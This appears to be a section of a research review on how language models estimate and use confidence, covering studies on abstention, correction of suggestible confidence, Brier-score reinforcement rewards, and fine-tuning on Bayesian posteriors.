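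Gemma gave too much weight both to contrary advice and to its own answer when it could see it. When the adviser disagreed with a visible first answer, these errors partly cancelled, leaving Gemma's confidence only about 9 points too high on average even though both errors were large. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o made the same two errors. These results measure confidence by token probability, and stated confidence might respond differently.

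### Does confidence guide the decision to answer?

If confidence represents how likely an answer is to be right, a model should use it to decide whether to answer. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether models do this.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured its confidence by token probability. When they repeated the questions with an option to abstain and a warning that "it's better to be safe than sorry", GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. The token probability from the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did, and GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was 77%.

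To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's activations towards high or low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers derived the steering direction by comparing questions with a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining to questions with a small gap. Adding that direction would change how often the model abstained even if it represented only a preference for answering. Such a preference would less easily explain the link between abstention and confidence measured before the model could abstain.

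Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the cost of a mistake instead. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. With confidence $c$, answering is worthwhile if

$$c - \lambda(1-c) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

so the threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The ten models hardly changed how often they answered as the penalty rose. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, but with penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched its own confidence only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

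Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, and it shouldn't have, because the penalty for a mistake doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The models' error was in deciding when to answer. Wang and colleagues show that software could reduce the losses by comparing each model's stated confidence with the threshold and abstaining when it was too low. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.69 to −0.004. But a program that always abstained would have scored 0, more than any of the ten models did even with this help, so the improvement is poor evidence that their confidence identified the right questions to answer.

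The two results are compatible, because models may abstain mainly on the questions they are least confident about, as GPT-4o did, without raising their threshold when mistakes are penalized more heavily. The instructions also differed. Kumaran and colleagues did get models to change their threshold, but they stated it as a percentage, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from a penalty. Even with the threshold stated, GPT-4o was much too cautious. With an instructed threshold of 46%, it abstained half the time when it was 80% confident. Gemma hardly responded to the same instructions, so the researchers tried twenty rewordings and used the one that worked best.

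A third study suggests that stated confidence reflects a model's willingness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide whether to show each answer to a user or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probability predicted both about equally well.

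Even perfectly calibrated confidence would predict a model's decisions somewhat better than it predicted correctness. If a model withdrew every answer below 70% confidence and kept the rest, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, but some of its 90% answers would still be wrong. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did not predict correctness (0.49). This test assumes that token probability captures most of the model's evidence about the answer. That assumption is doubtful for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

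### Claims the model knows little about

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose another cause of overconfidence, which they call suggestibility. A model that knows little about a claim may accept it simply because the question mentions it. In one of their examples, a model is asked in separate conversations whether the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and whether he was born in 1990. It gives each claim 90% confidence, although at most one can be true.

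To test this, they had Qwen3-8B produce ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and measured P(True) for each answer separately. If the model recognised its own ignorance, the ten values would add up to about 1 on questions it knew and about 0 on those it didn't. Instead, the total was higher on average for questions it got wrong than for those it got right.

Their correction divides the confidence in an answer by the total over that answer and its rivals:

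$$c_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{c_0}{\max(1,\; c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k)}$$

Here $c_0$ is the confidence in the main answer and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the confidences in the rival answers the model generated. For the two birth years, the total is 1.8, so the corrected confidence in each is 0.9/1.8, or 50%. If the model also gave 60% to 1985, the total would be 2.4 and the confidence in 1980 would fall to 38%. If it gave 70% to 1980 and 10% to 1990, the total would be below 1 and the confidence in 1980 would stay at 70%, since the true year might be missing from the list.

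A separate model estimates which answers imply or contradict each other, so that rival answers with the same meaning are not counted twice. If "1990" appears in two wordings, each gets half the weight. Without this step, the calibration error of the corrected scores for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also averaged the corrected score with agreement across samples. The table gives ECE followed by AUROC.

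| Model and questions | P(True) | Corrected P(True) | Average with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

The correction raised AUROC in every row, so unlike most of the steering above, it did more than lower all the confidence numbers. It works less well when only written output is available, as with GPT-4.1, whose corrected stated confidence had an AUROC of just 0.607.

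The correction can't help when a model has settled on one wrong answer and rejects the alternatives, as GPT-4o-mini did when it was sure that AFC meant "Asian Football Confederation". It also removes some information about the weight of evidence. If a model gave "heads next" and "tails next" 80% each after one head in two tosses, and 50% each after twenty heads in forty, the correction would return 50% in both cases. That is right for the next toss, but the totals before the division, 1.6 and 1.0, would show which belief rested on less evidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested answers from memory, so it is unknown whether this total falls when a model receives a useful document.

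### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence $q$, its reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A model that answers correctly with 90% confidence gets 0.99, and one that answers wrongly with 90% confidence gets −0.81. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward works out as

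$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The remaining term, $p^2$, increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule has both properties. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it gives an honest 50% answer an expected reward of $0.5 - \ln 2$, or about −0.19. An absurd answer with 0% confidence gets 0. A model could therefore get a higher reward by giving obviously wrong answers.

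Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model both, one or neither of these paragraphs, but always eight paragraphs in total, so it couldn't judge whether the evidence was complete by counting paragraphs. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training and of a later test in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems. Both studies tested their models on questions like those used in training and on several other kinds.

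| Study and reward | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Damani, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Lee and Lee, correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Lee and Lee, with Brier penalty | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
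| Lee and Lee, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The Brier penalty improved calibration in every case and generally reduced accuracy only slightly, although a third model, a version of Llama 8B, lost seven points of accuracy on maths. The remaining calibration error was larger on unfamiliar questions, at about 0.2 in both studies.

The low calibration error of 0.03 also overstates how much the model learned about individual questions. Reporting 62% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.235 on these questions, compared with the trained model's 0.21. The trained model's AUROC was 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 that Damani and colleagues got from the token probability of the ordinarily trained model's answers.

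How well the training carries over to other kinds of questions may depend on the questions used in training. Lee and Lee also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Brier penalty, but on maths problems. On other kinds of questions, its AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.68 for the same model after training with missing paragraphs. The two studies used different test questions, so this comparison is only suggestive. Maths problems normally contain everything needed to solve them, so they give a model little practice in noticing missing evidence.

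Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, has the model report a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. It penalises any difference between the two numbers when the answer is correct, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced calibration error further in all three models they tested.

However, the extra penalties remove the guarantee that honest reporting maximises the reward. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and both new penalties are as strong as the Brier penalty, the reward is highest when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. Because the models were already overconfident, lowering their stated confidence would improve their calibration even if they became no better at judging their answers. The improvement in AUROC, for instance from 0.76 to 0.83 on maths for Qwen3-8B, is better evidence that the method adds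 something useful.

### Why a calibrated model can still ignore weight

The proof that honesty pays refers to the probability that an answer is right, but a model can state only the probability that follows from whatever it notices. If it notices features $f$ of the question and evidence, the report that earns the highest reward is

$$q(f) = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid f)$$

This confidence report is perfectly calibrated whichever features the model uses. A model that used no features would report its overall accuracy every time, and one that used only how striking the text was would report its average accuracy on equally striking text.

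If every training example contains ten spins of the spun coin that lands on its favoured side three times in five, the proportion of heads determines the exact posterior. Six heads, for example, give a probability of 0.69 that the coin favours heads. A model could get the best possible reward by learning to convert proportions into probabilities, without ever learning that the number of spins matters. Given 24 heads in 40 spins, it would still report 0.69, when the right answer is 0.96.

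A similar problem arises when striking text in the training set usually comes from reliable sources. Suppose half of the sources are reliable and half of the texts are striking. Answers based on a reliable source are right 90% of the time, and answers based on an unreliable one 50% of the time. The table compares a model that uses only the style with one that uses only the source. A lower Brier score means a higher reward.

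| Share of striking texts that come from reliable sources | Style reader's report, striking / plain | Brier score, style reader | Brier score, source reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 90% | 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.184 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.170 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated in every row. In the first row, they receive the same reward. In the second, reading the source improves the score by only 0.014, so training only weakly favors learning to do so if style is easier to read. Style becomes useless only when it varies independently of the source.

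If the association changes so that 90% of striking texts come from unreliable sources, the model trained on the second row will report 86% confidence on answers that are right 54% of the time, and 54% confidence on answers that are right 86% of the time. Its average confidence will still equal its average accuracy.

Varying the evidence is therefore as important as the choice of reward. Damani and colleagues varied it by removing relevant paragraphs while keeping the number of paragraphs the same, and NOVA mixes useful, useless and false passages. A training set meant to teach models about the weight of evidence would also need to vary the number of observations, the source's track record and whether reports are copies, while keeping the evidence's apparent strength fixed. Each question should appear with several kinds of evidence, because Llama 3.1 8B learned to abstain based on the type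 of question when that type predicted whether the text was sufficient.

### Training on an ideal observer's answers

When the exact posterior is known, developers could train a model directly on it instead of rewarding the model for single outcomes, which are noisy. A correct answer is consistent with a right confidence of either 55% or 99%, so a model trained on outcomes needs many similar examples to learn the difference. With the exact posterior, each example includes the right confidence.

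*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, on models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's choices depend on fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. After each round, a Bayesian program can compute the probability of every possible set of preferences and use those probabilities to recommend the best flight.

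Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the program's recommendations and another on the flights users chose. On new examples, the first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%. The spread of the first copy's token probabilities over the three flights also followed the program's uncertainty more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the second copy. When the first copy disagreed with the program, it typically gave most of its probability to the program's second choice.

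The program's guesses are better training data than the user's real choices because, in the early rounds, those choices often depend on preferences that the model can't yet know. The program's recommendation is the best answer available from the evidence so far, so it is easier to learn from. With unlimited data, the user's real choices should teach calibrated probabilities, for the same reason that pretraining does. Training on the program's recommendations should eventually push the model to put all its probability on the recommended flight, even when the program is unsure. Both trained copies were in fact more decisive than the program.

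Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried to recover the models' beliefs about the user from their activations. The copy trained on recommendations encoded beliefs closer to the program's, and its recommendations followed from those beliefs more consistently. Giving its beliefs to the other copy improved that copy's recommendations, but they were still worse than the first copy's. So the training seems to have changed both what the model inferred and how it used what it inferred.

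Neither copy learned to state a confidence, and the training data contained recommendations instead of probabilities. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compared exact posteriors with the predictions of small transformers, the type of network used in language models. The transformers could come close to the exact answers in controlled tasks, so such networks can learn the calculation, but the experiment doesn't show that a large model would apply it to ordinary documents.

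Shao and colleagues' problems about dependent reports could be suitable training data for stated confidence, because each has an exact posterior and the dependence varies while the reports stay the same. Telling models to count each source once replaced one error with another, but training against exact posteriors would penalise both overcounting and undercounting. A test of this training would have to use evidence that can't easily be counted, such as witness statements or search results. Models that write out counts already weigh coin tosses almost correctly, so improvement on coin problems might only reflect better arithmetic.
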